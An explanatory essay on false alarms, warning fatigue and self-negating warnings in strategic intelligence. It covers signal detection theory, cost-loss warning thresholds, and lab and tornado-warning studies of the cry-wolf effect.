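# False alarms, warning fatigue and self-negating warnings in strategic intelligence

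## What a warning, a false alarm and a self-negating warning are

Governments keep intelligence services partly to avoid being surprised by an attack. In the United States, warning became a separate discipline after Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, finds that practitioners rather than academics developed the literature on it. The purpose of warning is to tell leaders that an adversary will probably attack, early enough for them to act. But attacks are rare and the signs of them ambiguous, so a service that warns often enough to catch most attacks will also warn of some that never come. Each alert costs money and causes disruption. After several alerts with no attack, leaders may respond less to the next one, an effect known as warning fatigue or the cry-wolf effect.

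When no attack follows an alert, it is hard to establish why. The adversary may never have planned an attack, may have planned one and postponed it, or may have dropped the plan on finding the defenders ready.

### Strategic and tactical warning

A strategic warning is a judgment that an adversary is probably preparing to attack, delivered early enough for leaders to act. A tactical warning is notice that an attack is about to begin or has begun. Analysts infer strategic warnings from troop movements, supply build-ups and politics, while tactical warnings come from observation, often by machine. *Probable Intelligence Warning of Soviet Attack on the US* (1961), a US national estimate, accordingly covers only the warning that intelligence might give before a launch, not the detection of missiles in flight by radar and other devices.

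A government can have one without the other. *Strategic Warning*, an early-1970s article by the veteran US warning analyst Grabo, gives the Soviet attack on Japanese forces in Manchuria in August 1945 as a clear example. The Japanese watched the Soviet build-up for about seven months. They judged correctly that an attack was coming, and by July they had concluded, again correctly, that Soviet forces would be ready at any time after 1 August. They still had no immediate warning when the attack came, around midnight on 8–9 August. Grabo argues that the conspicuous preparations (large deployments and stockpiling) happen weeks or months ahead. The steps left for the last days (final orders, the issue of ammunition, night moves to the start line) are hard to see, so the evidence may thin out just before an attack.

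The two sorts of false alarm also differ in how soon they can be recognized. If a radar operator mistakes a satellite for a missile, the error becomes clear when no missile lands. It may take years to establish that a strategic warning was mistaken.

### A warning and the decision to act on it

A warning is a communication to someone else, who decides what to do about it. Proctor (2023), in *(Re)defining Warning*, quotes Grabo's axiom that a warning does not exist until it has reached the policymaker, who must know he has been warned.

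Davis (2003), a scholar at the CIA's Sherman Kent Center, insisted that the decision to act belongs to policymakers. He used the attacks of 11 September 2001 to show how far action can fall short of a warning. He argued from the public record that intelligence officers had warned that a major al-Qaeda attack inside the United States was increasingly likely, and that officials had received the warning and believed it. The government still did not take protective measures to match the warning.

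Writers on warning disagree about whether a warning can succeed if nobody acts on it. Grabo called such warnings useless, and Proctor finds that most of the literature agrees. He also reports a less demanding standard from the handbook of the Defense Warning Network, the Pentagon's warning organisation, under which a good warning enables a decision, including a decision not to act. This standard is better for judging false alarms, because requiring action would give an intelligence service a reason to exaggerate and would count a sound warning as a failure if a minister weighed it and chose to wait.

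Separating the issuing of a warning from the response to it also helps establish whether the warning could have made an adversary call off an attack. It might have if it led to a mobilisation or the government published it, but not if it stayed in a locked file and changed nothing. Each step also has its own warning threshold, which is the probability of attack above which a service issues a warning or a government acts on one. Where to set each threshold depends on how much harm the possible errors would do.

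### Counting warnings and attacks

One can classify any past period by whether the service warned and whether an attack came. A warning before an attack is a hit. An attack without a warning is a missed warning. A warning that no attack followed in the expected period is an apparent false alarm, whatever the reason no attack came. "False alarm" on its own means only a warning of an attack that the adversary was not going to make.

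Suppose that a service watches ten borders for twenty years, and each year either warns or does not warn about each border. That makes 200 periods, with these invented counts:

| | Attack | No attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 8 (hits) | 19 (apparent false alarms) | 27 |
| No warning | 2 (missed warnings) | 171 (quiet periods) | 173 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The base rate, which is how often the event occurs in comparable periods before considering evidence about the current one, is 10 in 200, or 5 per cent. The service warned of eight of the ten attacks. Its false-alarm rate, the share of periods without an attack in which it gave a warning, is 19 out of 190, or 10 per cent. Its false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings after which no attack came, is 19 out of 27, or 70 per cent. Both figures count the same 19 false alarms. The head of the service would rather quote the rate,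 but the ratio better describes the experience of the minister who received all 27 warnings.

The gap between them comes from the base rate. Write *p* for the base rate, *h* for the share of attacks that the service warns of, and *f* for the false-alarm rate. Then

false-alarm ratio = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *hp*].

With *p* = 0.05, *h* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.1, the ratio is 0.095 / 0.135, or 70 per cent. If *p* falls to 0.01 and the service is just as skilled, the ratio rises to 0.099 / 0.107, or about 93 per cent. Services that watch for very rare attacks will therefore look bad to their readers even when they are good at the job.

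The two errors do not carry the same penalty. One view Proctor quotes is that a false alarm is much easier to forgive than a failure to predict an attack that happens, though other writers he cites think either error can do damage. The blame asymmetry is the difference between the two penalties. When it is large, it tempts analysts into overwarning, which means warning more often or more strongly than the evidence and the stakes justify.

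### Why no attack may follow a warning

The nineteen apparent false alarms in the table may not all be mistakes. In an invented crisis between two neighbours, Marland and Toria, Marland's intelligence service reports on 1 March that Toria has moved three divisions to the border, with fuel, ammunition and field hospitals. It puts the probability of an attack within the month at 70 per cent. Marland's cabinet calls up reservists and sends two brigades forward. Toria does not attack in March. In mid-April its divisions return to barracks, and its foreign ministry announces the end of a scheduled exercise.

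At least four histories fit these events:

1. Toria never meant to attack. Its president wanted a concession over river water and massed troops to get it. The warning was a false alarm.
2. Toria postponed the attack. The army had orders for 20 March, floods closed the roads, and the general staff moved the date to September. The warning was right about the intention and wrong about the month.
3. Toria called the attack off because of the response. The army had orders for 20 March, but its scouts saw Marland's brigades arrive on the 14th, and the president, who had counted on surprise, cancelled. This is a self-negating warning: a correct warning that leads to a response which stops the event it predicted.
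4. The less likely outcome occurred. The president had not made up his mind. He would attack if an ally promised support, and on 1 March the chance of that really was about 70 per cent. The ally refused, for reasons that had nothing to do with Marland. The service had stated the odds correctly, and a 30 per cent chance comes up three times in ten.

In every version, Marland's cabinet sees the same photographs, quiet month, withdrawal and press release. The versions differ in orders and conversations inside Toria, which any state would hide. Even in hindsight, analysts may be unable to tell the versions apart. In 1950, China waited some weeks before it entered the Korean War, and then another month before its main offensive. About two decades later, Grabo wrote that she believed military reasons explained most of the delay, but she admitted that she could not prove it. Others attributed the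 delay to political indecision or negotiations with Moscow.

Yet each history calls for a different response next time. If Toria was bluffing, Marland should put less weight on troop movements. If Toria postponed the attack, Marland should still be on guard in September. If the brigades stopped the attack, the call-up was worthwhile and Marland should be ready to repeat it. If the president was undecided and the odds were sound, one quiet spring is no reason to change anything. A cabinet that treats the warning as a mistake in all four histories will relax in August, when a postponed attack may be only weeks away.

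Practitioners have long recognised part of this division. Davis wrote that policymakers remember warnings that turned out to be "false or aborted positives". But the boundaries are not sharp. Grabo notes that commanders have postponed attacks, or brought them forward, simply because they thought the enemy had learned the date, and such a postponement is partly an effect of the warning. She also describes states that mass forces hoping the threat alone will make the opponent give in, and fight only if it doesn't. Such a state is somewhere between bluffing and being undecided.

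The undecided president also differs in kind from the other cases. Bluff, postponement and cancellation are actions by an adversary, whereas "the less likely outcome occurred" describes what the warning claimed. That description applies most clearly where there was no settled intention to discover. A task force of the Director of Central Intelligence wrote in 1992, in a passage that Proctor quotes, that intelligence cannot easily anticipate decisions that the actors have not yet made. A single quiet month cannot show whether 70 per cent was the right number. Judging that requires a series of forecasts whose calibration can be checked, meaning how well the stated probabilities match how often the events occur.

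Recognising a self-negating warning requires knowing what would have happened if nobody had given or heeded it. No one can observe that, and the better the response works, the less evidence remains that there was a threat. This difficulty is often called Handel's paradox, after the strategist Michael Handel.

Suppose that someone with access to every adversary's files sorted the nineteen apparent false alarms in the table and found eight bluffs, five postponements, three attacks called off because of the response and three decisions that went the less likely way. An outsider would still compute a false-alarm ratio of 70 per cent, but only the eight bluffs, or 30 per cent of the twenty-seven warnings, were false alarms in the strict sense. A postponement can also count against the service twice. If the service lets a warning lapse and the attack comes the following year, the table will show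 an apparent false alarm and then a missed warning, although the original judgment was sound. In some of the 171 quiet periods, too, an adversary may have prepared an attack and abandoned it without anyone noticing.

### How official definitions have varied

Everything so far relies on the phrase "the expected period". The length of that period depends on what a warning claims, which American officials have never settled.

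When Grabo wrote, the dictionary of the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined strategic warning as a notification that enemy-initiated hostilities "may be imminent". In 1975 William Colby, as Director of Central Intelligence, signed a directive with a much looser definition. *Strategic Warning* (1975) defines the term as the "earliest possible warning" that the Soviet Union, the Warsaw Pact, China or North Korea "is considering" military action beyond its borders, or is using its forces there in ways that might threaten a confrontation with the United States. By 1979, when Stansfield Turner was Director, a general definition had replaced the one that listed countries. Under *National Intelligence Warning* (1979), strategic warning concerns the threat of hostilities and may come at any time before they start, while tactical warning begins only once the enemy has launched the attack.

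Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, found the word "imminent" still in use in a 2011 instruction of US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces. The instruction also stated that the notice might come "minutes, hours, days, or longer" before hostilities. Hayes points out that a reader could take this to mean missiles already in the air or signs of an attack some days off. Two years later, the Department of Defense's *The Defense Warning Network* (2013) defined warning in general as a "communication and acknowledgment of dangers" implicit in an opponent's activities, without requiring the dangers to be imminent.

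Scholars have distinguished tactical from strategic warning in other ways. Davis reserved tactical warning for specific incidents and strategic warning for changes in the general level of danger. John Gentry and Joseph Gordon, in a history of warning that Proctor treats as one of the two major works in the field, put the horizon of strategic warning at six months to two years. Proctor would drop both adjectives, largely for bureaucratic reasons. An office responsible for warning six months to two years ahead can disclaim any problem outside that period. This is a fair objection to fixed time bands, but inferring that an adversary is preparing would still differ from observing that it has started, whatever the two were called.

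Of all these variations, requiring a warning to say that an attack is imminent adds most to the count of apparent false alarms, because it makes the date part of the claim. In the history where Toria postponed until September, a warning that Toria was probably preparing to attack was correct, but a warning that an attack was imminent expired at the end of March and is wrongly counted as a false alarm. Such delays are common. Grabo cites figures from Barton Whaley's 1969 study of surprise and deception, covering 162 operations with a set date: about 44 per cent started late, 5 per cent started early and only 51 per cent kept to schedule. Even an analyst who had read all the attackers' orders would have had the wrong date in nearly half the cases. Some of the delays will have been too short to outlast a warning, but others were long. In Laos, a North Vietnamese offensive that US analysts forecast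 in October 1969 came in mid-February 1970. Grabo therefore defined strategic warning as a forecast of probable attack, and ranked the prediction of timing as the least reliable judgment an analyst can make.

The demand for imminence raises the share of warnings that look false, but not necessarily their number, because analysts who must show that an attack is imminent may hold back and miss it. Grabo thought that something like this happened before the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968. US intelligence reported clearly that Soviet forces could invade, but it put off judging whether they would, apparently because it expected more specific evidence, which did not arrive in time.

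Dropping the time limit altogether also creates a problem, because a warning that Toria will attack some day can never be proved wrong. Colby's test of whether a state "is considering" action is looser still. If Toria's generals debated an invasion and rejected it, a warning that Toria was considering one was true even though no attack was going to follow.

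## Deciding how much evidence justifies a warning

Once a service settles what its warnings claim, it must decide how strong the evidence has to be before it issues one. Signal detection theory, which grew out of military work on spotting aircraft by radar, describes the tradeoff between missing attacks and raising false alarms. McClelland recommended the theory to American intelligence agencies in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance* (2011), mainly because it separates the quality of the evidence from the readiness to warn.

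### One body of evidence, two kinds of error

Suppose an intelligence service reduces its reports on a neighbouring country to a single score each week. Scores tend to be higher when an attack is coming than in quiet weeks, but the two ranges overlap because armies also move for exercises and attackers hide what they can. The service picks a cut-off and warns whenever the score exceeds it. Swets (1992), in *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*, described this step as converting graded evidence into a yes-or-no decision. Lowering the cut-off catches more attacks but also produces more false alarms. With the same evidence, moving the cut-off cannot reduce both missed attacks and false alarms.

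A graph can show this, with the hit rate (the share of attacks that the service warns of) on the vertical axis and the false-alarm rate on the horizontal. A service that never warns sits at the bottom left, with zero on both, and one that always warns sits at the top right, with 100 per cent on both. Guesswork produces the straight diagonal between them, because a service that warns at random in 30 per cent of weeks will warn of 30 per cent of attacks and raise false alarms in 30 per cent of quiet weeks. Useful evidence bends the line towards the top left corner, producing what statisticians call a receiver operating characteristic, or ROC, curve. Changing the threshold moves a service along its curve, while better evidence, such as a new source on the enemy's general staff, lifts the whole curve.

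A common measure of how far the curve rises above the diagonal is

d′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal distribution. Guesswork scores zero.

Take a service that watches one border for 1,000 weeks, in five of which an attack comes. It has a hit rate of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, so d′ is about 2.5. It will give 4 correct warnings and about 50 false ones (5 per cent of 995). If the scores in both kinds of week follow normal distributions of equal spread, the same service could get any of these results from the same evidence:

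| Warn when the chance of attack that week reaches | Attacks warned of, out of 5 | False alarms, in 995 quiet weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 4.8 | 199 |
| 1.3% | 4.0 | 50 |
| 2% | 3.8 | 35 |
| 11% | 2.4 | 6 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 0.2 | 0.01 |

If the service warned only when an attack was more likely than not, it would hardly ever raise a false alarm but would miss four attacks in five. To catch 90 per cent of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, it would need evidence with a d′ of about 3.3.

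An outsider can easily mistake a move along the curve for a change in competence. McClelland points out that American intelligence missed the attacks of 11 September 2001 and then wrongly claimed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. He also pairs two naval disasters. In May 1987 the USS *Stark* tracked an Iraqi aircraft but did not judge it hostile, and its missiles killed 37 sailors. In July 1988 the USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. He suggests that each miss led people to lower their thresholds. Laboratory experiments show that observers shift their thresholds when the consequences of misses and false alarms change. The historical pairs are weaker evidence, since a miss followed by a false alarm could easily occur even if the threshold never moved.

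### Why most warnings of a rare attack are false

With 4 hits and about 50 false alarms, the service has a false-alarm ratio of 93 per cent, because attacks on this border are so rare. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* describes the same effect at a 2017 football final in Cardiff, where police facial-recognition software scanned about 170,000 fans and flagged 2,470 of them, 2,297 wrongly. The software's false-alarm ratio was also 93 per cent, although it wrongly flagged less than 2 per cent of the crowd.

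Judging a warning service by its share of correct calls favors one that never warns. Such a service would be right in 995 weeks out of 1,000, while the one in the example is right in about 949. McClelland rejects percentage correct as a measure for this reason.

A better test of a warning is how much it changes the estimated probability of attack. The base rate here is 0.5 per cent a week. After a warning from this service, the probability is 4 in 54, or about 7 per cent, which is roughly fifteen times higher. Whether 7 per cent is enough to justify acting depends on the expense and disruption of acting.

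### The cost-loss rule

Weather forecasters use a simple calculation for such decisions. Let *p* be the probability of attack, *C* the cost of acting, *L* the loss from an attack on an unprepared country, and *r* the share of that loss which acting avoids. A government that does nothing expects to lose *pL*. If it acts, it pays *C* for certain and still expects to lose *p*(1 − *r*)*L*. Acting is at least as good when

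*C* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L* ≤ *pL*, which simplifies to *p* ≥ *C*/(*rL*).

With *C* = 1, *L* = 100 and *r* = 0.5, the threshold is 1/50, or 2 per cent. At that probability the government expects to lose 2 either way.

A government following this rule will sometimes act when there is a 98 per cent chance that nothing will happen. Most of its alerts will prove unnecessary, but the policy will still save more than it costs. In the table, acting at 2 per cent leads to about 39 alerts at a total cost of 39, while being prepared for 3.8 attacks saves about 188.

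Two per cent is also far below "probably". A government that wants to use the rule therefore needs to hear about small chances of disaster as well as the judgments a service would issue as strategic warnings. The probabilities need to be given as numbers or in words with an agreed meaning. McClelland searched several years of unclassified US national estimates and found that they seldom used their official scale of probability words. They much more often used words like "could", which a minister cannot compare with 2 per cent.

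The share of the loss that a warning avoids, *r*, depends on how much time it leaves to respond. If reservists need ten days to reach the front, ten days' warning might avoid half the loss and three days' warning only a tenth, which would raise the threshold from 2 to 10 per cent. Waiting for better evidence can therefore raise the probability needed to justify a warning. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) models this decision formally. In each period, the analyst updates the probability that the enemy has reached each stage of preparation, projects when the attack might come, and compares issuing an alert now with waiting one more period. Every alert has a fixed cost, whether true or false, and a correct warning that arrives too late for the planned response also incurs the cost of a failure. Waiting therefore makes sense only if the next reports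 might change the decision and would still leave time to carry it out.

### The cost of a false alarm to credibility

The basic rule is to warn when the probability of a threat reaches the cost of responding divided by the loss a response would prevent. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies this rule to Aesop's shepherd boy. Sending six villagers up a hill for an hour would cost about $60 at modern prices, and losing three sheep would cost about $600, so the boy should have cried wolf at a probability of 10 per cent, even though up to 90 per cent of his cries might then have been false. The rule assumes that people respond to each alert as if they had forgotten the last one, but the villagers stopped coming after two or three.

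If a false alarm weakens the response to later warnings, it has a further cost, *K*. A government that acts pays *K* only when no attack was coming, so it should act when

*C* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*K* ≤ *pL*, or *p* ≥ (*C* + *K*)/(*rL* + *K*).

With *K* = 5 and the other values as before, the threshold rises from 2 per cent to 6/55, or about 11 per cent, even though *K* is only one-twentieth the size of *L*. In the table, this increase cuts false alarms from 35 to 6, but it also cuts the number of attacks that the service warns of from 3.8 to 2.4. In the border example, the chance of attack after an average warning is 7 per cent, which is above the 2 per cent threshold but below the 11 per cent one.

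Doctors also count the harm of a needless intervention separately. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* assigns this harm a value of 5, compared with 15 for a disease that doctors detect and treat and 95 for one that they miss. Those values put the threshold for intervening at 5/85, or about 6 per cent. But the 5 covers risks to the patient from tests and treatment, which a doctor can observe more directly than a minister can observe lost credibility.

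The value of *K* here is invented, and a single fixed number may be the wrong way to represent warning fatigue. Roulston and Smith instead assumed that fewer people comply as the warning threshold falls. Where acting costs 1 per cent of the possible loss and users are only mildly intolerant of false alarms, they found that the best threshold was about 30 per cent. Using that threshold instead of 1 per cent cut expected costs by more than half. That result requires confident forecasts to be fairly common. Where they were rare and users were very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold saved less than 5 per cent, because such users respond only to near-certainty, which forecasters can seldom offer. Surprise attack looks more like the second case, at least in that confident forecasts are rare. Roulston and Smith also acknowledged that the real relation between false alarms and compliance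 was poorly understood, so *K* has to be estimated by measuring how people respond.

A service that privately adds *K* to its calculations may also withhold a 5 per cent risk that its government would have wanted to know about. Roulston and Smith argued that forecasters who issue probabilities should not adjust them to allow for users' reactions. The same approach suits intelligence, with the service reporting the 5 per cent risk and the leaders deciding whether a call-up at that level of risk would use up too much public patience.

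### Graded alerts and cheap measures

A government with only one level of alert must use the same threshold for cancelling leave and for mobilising the army. With several levels, it can set a different threshold for each. *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings* (Economou, Stephenson and colleagues, 2016) applies this approach to the British Met Office's green, yellow, amber and red weather warnings. In its example, protective measures cost the user 4 under yellow, 12 under amber and 25 under red. If severe weather occurs, the total cost is 100 under green, 52 under yellow, 34 under amber and 25 under red.

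Suppose the weather will be either harmless or severe. On these figures, a yellow warning is worth issuing once the probability of severe weather reaches about 8 per cent, an amber warning at 31 per cent and a red warning at 59 per cent. If red were the only warning, it would be worth issuing at 25 per cent. With three levels, people begin to protect themselves at about a third of that probability and put off the most expensive measures until the probability is more than double 25 per cent.

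A government should judge each step by what it adds, and take the next one when the probability of attack reaches the extra cost divided by the extra loss avoided. Suppose that dispersing aircraft and cancelling leave costs 0.05 and avoids a tenth of the loss of 100. The threshold is then 0.05 divided by 10, or 0.5 per cent. The service in the example would trigger these measures in about 111 weeks out of 1,000, at a total cost of less than 6, and the country would be partly ready for between four and five of the five attacks. Scientific American makes the same point about fire alarms, most of which are false, describing them as a small inconvenience in exchange for saved lives.

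A measure is easier to justify if it is reversible as well as cheap. Aircraft can fly back the next morning, whereas reservists who have left their jobs cost the economy something even if the army sends them home within days. A reversible step also gives a government time to look for more evidence. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) gives physicians two thresholds. They withhold treatment below the lower one, test between the two, and treat without further tests above the upper one. In intelligence, the equivalent of a test is a reconnaissance flight or an extra satellite pass, which a service can justify on a suspicion far too weak for anything the public would notice.

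The lower alert levels have to provide some protection. If a yellow alert changes nothing in practice, *r* is zero and no probability justifies issuing it.

### The argument against waiting for unambiguous warning

Some military plans assume that unmistakable signs will appear in the final days before a war. Copple, a researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses, once watched American officers discuss what such a sign would be for more than 90 minutes without agreeing. In *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, Copple (2024) argues that planners should stop relying on such signs and plan around ambiguous warning instead, using the adversary's posture and readiness for war.

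Israel in 1973 is one of Copple's two main cases. Israel planned on having 48 hours of clear notice, enough to call up the reserves. Its military intelligence watched Egyptian airfields because Egyptian doctrine was to open a war with air strikes, but Egypt had decided to cross the Suez Canal with ground forces first. Egypt had also held yearly exercises near the canal since the late 1960s, and days before the attack it announced the release of 20,000 reservists. Israel ordered a partial call-up only on the morning of 6 October, the day the war began.

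The signal detection table supports Copple's point that demanding certainty is dangerous. A service with fairly good evidence that waited for a 90 per cent chance would warn of about one attack in 26. Pearl Harbor, Copple's other case, also supports the point. After the Japanese carriers went silent, the American naval intelligence officer Edward Layton assumed that they were still in home waters. Blum and Paté-Cornell applied their model to the same weeks and concluded that the silence carried considerable information. They found that no single attack was very likely, but that the possible losses were large enough for their method to have helped the decision-makers. However, they chose the signals with knowledge of the outcome, which an analyst in 1941 did not have.

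Copple's evidence is one-sided, however, because an attack came in both main cases. Copple writes that for every success like the warning before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine there have been "dozens" of failures, but gives no count. The article also leaves out how often ambiguous signs came to nothing and what it would have cost to respond to them. Because Egypt's exercises also massed troops at the canal, a plan that treated such a buildup as sufficient warning could have had Israel calling up its reserves every year.

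The word "ambiguous" does not set a threshold either. Copple links ambiguous warning to assessments of moderate and sometimes low confidence, and unambiguous warning to high confidence. But in the US estimates that McClelland examined, confidence refers to the scope and quality of the information, and separate words express likelihood, so an analyst can be highly confident that the chance of war is 10 per cent. Copple is right that no plan should depend on certainty, but a planner still needs to know which measures to take when the chance of war is 2 per cent and which to take when it is 30 per cent.

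The Ukraine case suggests that clearer warning would not settle this either. By Copple's account, American and British intelligence warned their governments three months before the invasion, while France and Germany did not believe that Vladimir Putin was serious. Yet the heaviest sanctions and most of the increase in lethal aid came only after Russian forces had crossed the border, according to a commentary in The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, which treats the delay as a failure to act on good intelligence. That criticism seems fair for the weapons, which needed time to arrive. It is less clearly fair for the sanctions, because a government that imposes them in advance can no longer threaten them.

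### What the rule leaves out

The cost-loss rule treats the attack as something like a storm, which comes or stays away regardless of what people do about it. An alert can frighten an adversary into striking first. Suppose that acting raises the probability of attack by *a*. The threshold becomes

*p* ≥ [*C* + *a*(1 − *r*)*L*]/(*rL*),

where *p* is still the probability if the government does nothing. With the original numbers and no credibility cost, an *a* of one percentage point raises the threshold from 2 to 3 per cent, and an *a* of five points raises it to 7. If the alert deters the adversary, *a* is negative and the threshold falls. A government may not even know whether *a* is positive or negative, and the answer can differ between measures. Dispersing bombers to remote airfields may look defensive, while loading them with weapons may not.

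The losses are another weak point. Economou and colleagues call eliciting them the most difficult and most important part of designing a warning system, and they argue that an agency is in a weak position if it can't state its losses and open them to outside scrutiny. They were writing about heavy rain in Devon. For a war, *L* includes deaths, occupation and perhaps the end of the state, and people who agree about the evidence may disagree about *L* by a factor of ten. If *L* is infinite, the rule recommends every precaution that would help at all, however remote the danger, which doesn't help a government divide a limited budget among several threats. The people who bear the burden of an alert may also not be the people it protects. Blum and Paté-Cornell set such conflicts aside by assuming that analyst and leader have the same preferences, but in practice an analyst's career concerns may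 raise or lower the threshold.

The probability estimate may be wrong. An analyst who says 5 per cent when the evidence supports 1 per cent will trigger alerts that the rule would not justify, and when attacks are rare, the error can take decades to show.

The calculation is still useful because a government can run it with a range of values. If *L* might be anywhere from 50 to 500, with *C* = 1 and *r* = 0.5, the threshold lies between 0.4 and 4 per cent. A probability of 20 per cent justifies a warning for any *L* in that range, and a probability of 0.1 per cent justifies none. At 2 per cent the decision depends on *L*, so leaders should debate its value rather than ask for more intelligence.

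## Estimating how much false alarms weaken later responses

To measure the credibility cost *K*, researchers would have to find out how much less people respond to a warning after a false alarm. Attacks are too rare to supply a sample, so most of the evidence comes from laboratory games and from American tornado and hurricane warnings. Several studies find that false alarms lower trust, but their results differ on whether people then do less in response to the next warning.

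### Discounting a source and tuning it out

A minister may respond less to a fifth alert than to the first because the earlier ones have convinced him that the source is poor. This discounting is a reasonable use of evidence. He may also have become habituated, meaning that he has heard the message so often that he no longer pays attention to it, however good the source. *Tale of Seven Alerts* (2021), a paper on American mobile-phone alerts, treats the two separately: repeated false alarms can reduce people's trust in an authority, while long exposure to repeated messages can lead people to disregard the contents.

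Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the amount of discounting that a record justifies. Suppose a source is equally likely to be good, in which case half its alerts come true, or poor, in which case one in ten does. A good source will produce three failed alerts in a row with a probability of 0.5³, or 0.125. For a poor source the figure is 0.9³, or 0.729. After three failures, the chance that the source is good has fallen from 50 per cent to

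0.125 / (0.125 + 0.729), or about 15 per cent.

The minister mainly needs to know the chance that the next alert will come true. That chance starts at 30 per cent and falls to 24, 19 and 16 per cent after one, two and three failures. If his threshold for acting is 20 per cent, he should stop responding after the second failure. If the threshold is 2 per cent, as in the earlier border example, he should respond to every alert, because even a poor source is right one time in ten.

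The effect of false alarms depends heavily on how much the minister trusted the source at the start. If he was 95 per cent sure that the source was good, three failures would leave him 77 per cent sure. A correct alert also restores much of the lost trust. If the fourth alert comes true, the chance that the source is good rises from 15 to 46 per cent. A minister who already knows how often a source is wrong learns nothing about its quality from another failure.

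Habituation, by contrast, should grow with the number of alerts, including those that come true. Sending fewer alerts might reduce it, but information about the source's quality should not. Few studies set out to separate the two mechanisms, but some results fit one better than the other.

### What laboratory experiments have found

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, who wrote a book on false alarms, *Cry Wolf* (1984), studied how their effect varied with the pacing of warnings, the probability of the threat, time pressure and people's opportunities to protect themselves. He also tried to restore credibility by explaining what had caused the false alarms.

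Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 per cent were true. About 90 per cent of the students matched their response rate to the reliability of the alarms. Matching departs from the cost-loss rule, although it resembles discounting in that the response follows the evidence. Under the rule, if a quarter of the alarms are true and nothing else distinguishes them, a person should answer all of them or none, depending on the costs. Someone who answers a quarter of them will miss most of the true ones.

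LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested whether people comply more with a source that raises fewer false alarms in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*. LeClerc (2014) describes the design in full in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*. Students played the manager of a road-maintenance company over 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting paid whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20 per cent. A computer aid recommended salting at a 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent chance of freezing, depending on the group. Half the groups also saw the probability of freezing. After exclusions, the analysis covered 354 people, or about 40 in each group.

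| Aid recommends salt at | Recommendations in 60 nights | False-alarm ratio | Freezes caught, out of 18 | Compliance, advice only | Cost per night, advice only | Cost per night, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 18 | 1.05 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 16 | 1.11 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 12 | 1.10 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 7 | 0.99 | $1,042 | $997 |

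The compliance score compares participants with a control group that saw only a temperature forecast. A score of 1 means the advice made no difference. The costs are averages based on the stated probabilities, so luck does not affect them.

Participants trusted the aid more when it raised fewer false alarms, but their behaviour did not change accordingly. Raising the threshold from 20 to 30 per cent, the kind of adjustment that Roulston and Smith proposed, had no significant effect on trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. Compliance fell at 40 per cent, perhaps because the aid missed 11 of the 18 freezes at that threshold. People seem to react to missed warnings as well as to false alarms, so a service that raises its threshold to protect its credibility may still lose some by missing more events.

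However, the false-alarm ratio in the experiment varied only from 53 to 68 per cent, whereas the border service's was 93 per cent. Most of the participants were about 19 years old, and they were playing for a few dollars. In an earlier version of the game, in which almost 60 per cent of the recommendations were false, participants stopped following the advice after an average of only three nights.

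People who can check warnings for themselves may be more selective about which ones they ignore. Air traffic controllers, for example, can check a collision alert against the aircraft on their screens. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined 495 automatic warnings of possible mid-air collisions, 45 per cent of them false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no evidence that they were ignoring the true ones.

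### What people do when storms come

The strongest field evidence of a cry-wolf effect comes from tornado casualties. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm ratio, a typical difference between areas, was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more expected deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more injuries. Simmons and Sutter also found that false alarms added about as many casualties as longer notice prevented. They concluded that the weather service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to warn of more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to reduce false alarms.

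But Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether people ignored warnings. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, came closer by telephoning 804 people after 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings, within a month of each, and asking what they had done. Residents of counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action. The survey had a response rate of only 11 per cent, and it overrepresented women, white people and those over 65.

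*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) reports a large regional survey in which people who thought the warning system was inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and those who trusted it less were less likely to say they would take shelter. This is what discounting predicts, but the warning in the survey was hypothetical.

By contrast, *Cry Wolf Effect* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a survey of 4,162 adults in the southeastern United States, found that neither a county's false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings it had received predicted whether people reported taking action. The odds that people reported acting rose by about 1 per cent with each additional percentage point in their estimate of how common false alarms were. Asked how a false alarm would affect them, 44 per cent said that they would be more critical of future warnings, but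 58 per cent said that they would be more likely to listen and follow directions. People reported much more relief and gratitude after false alarms than during the warnings, and no more anger.

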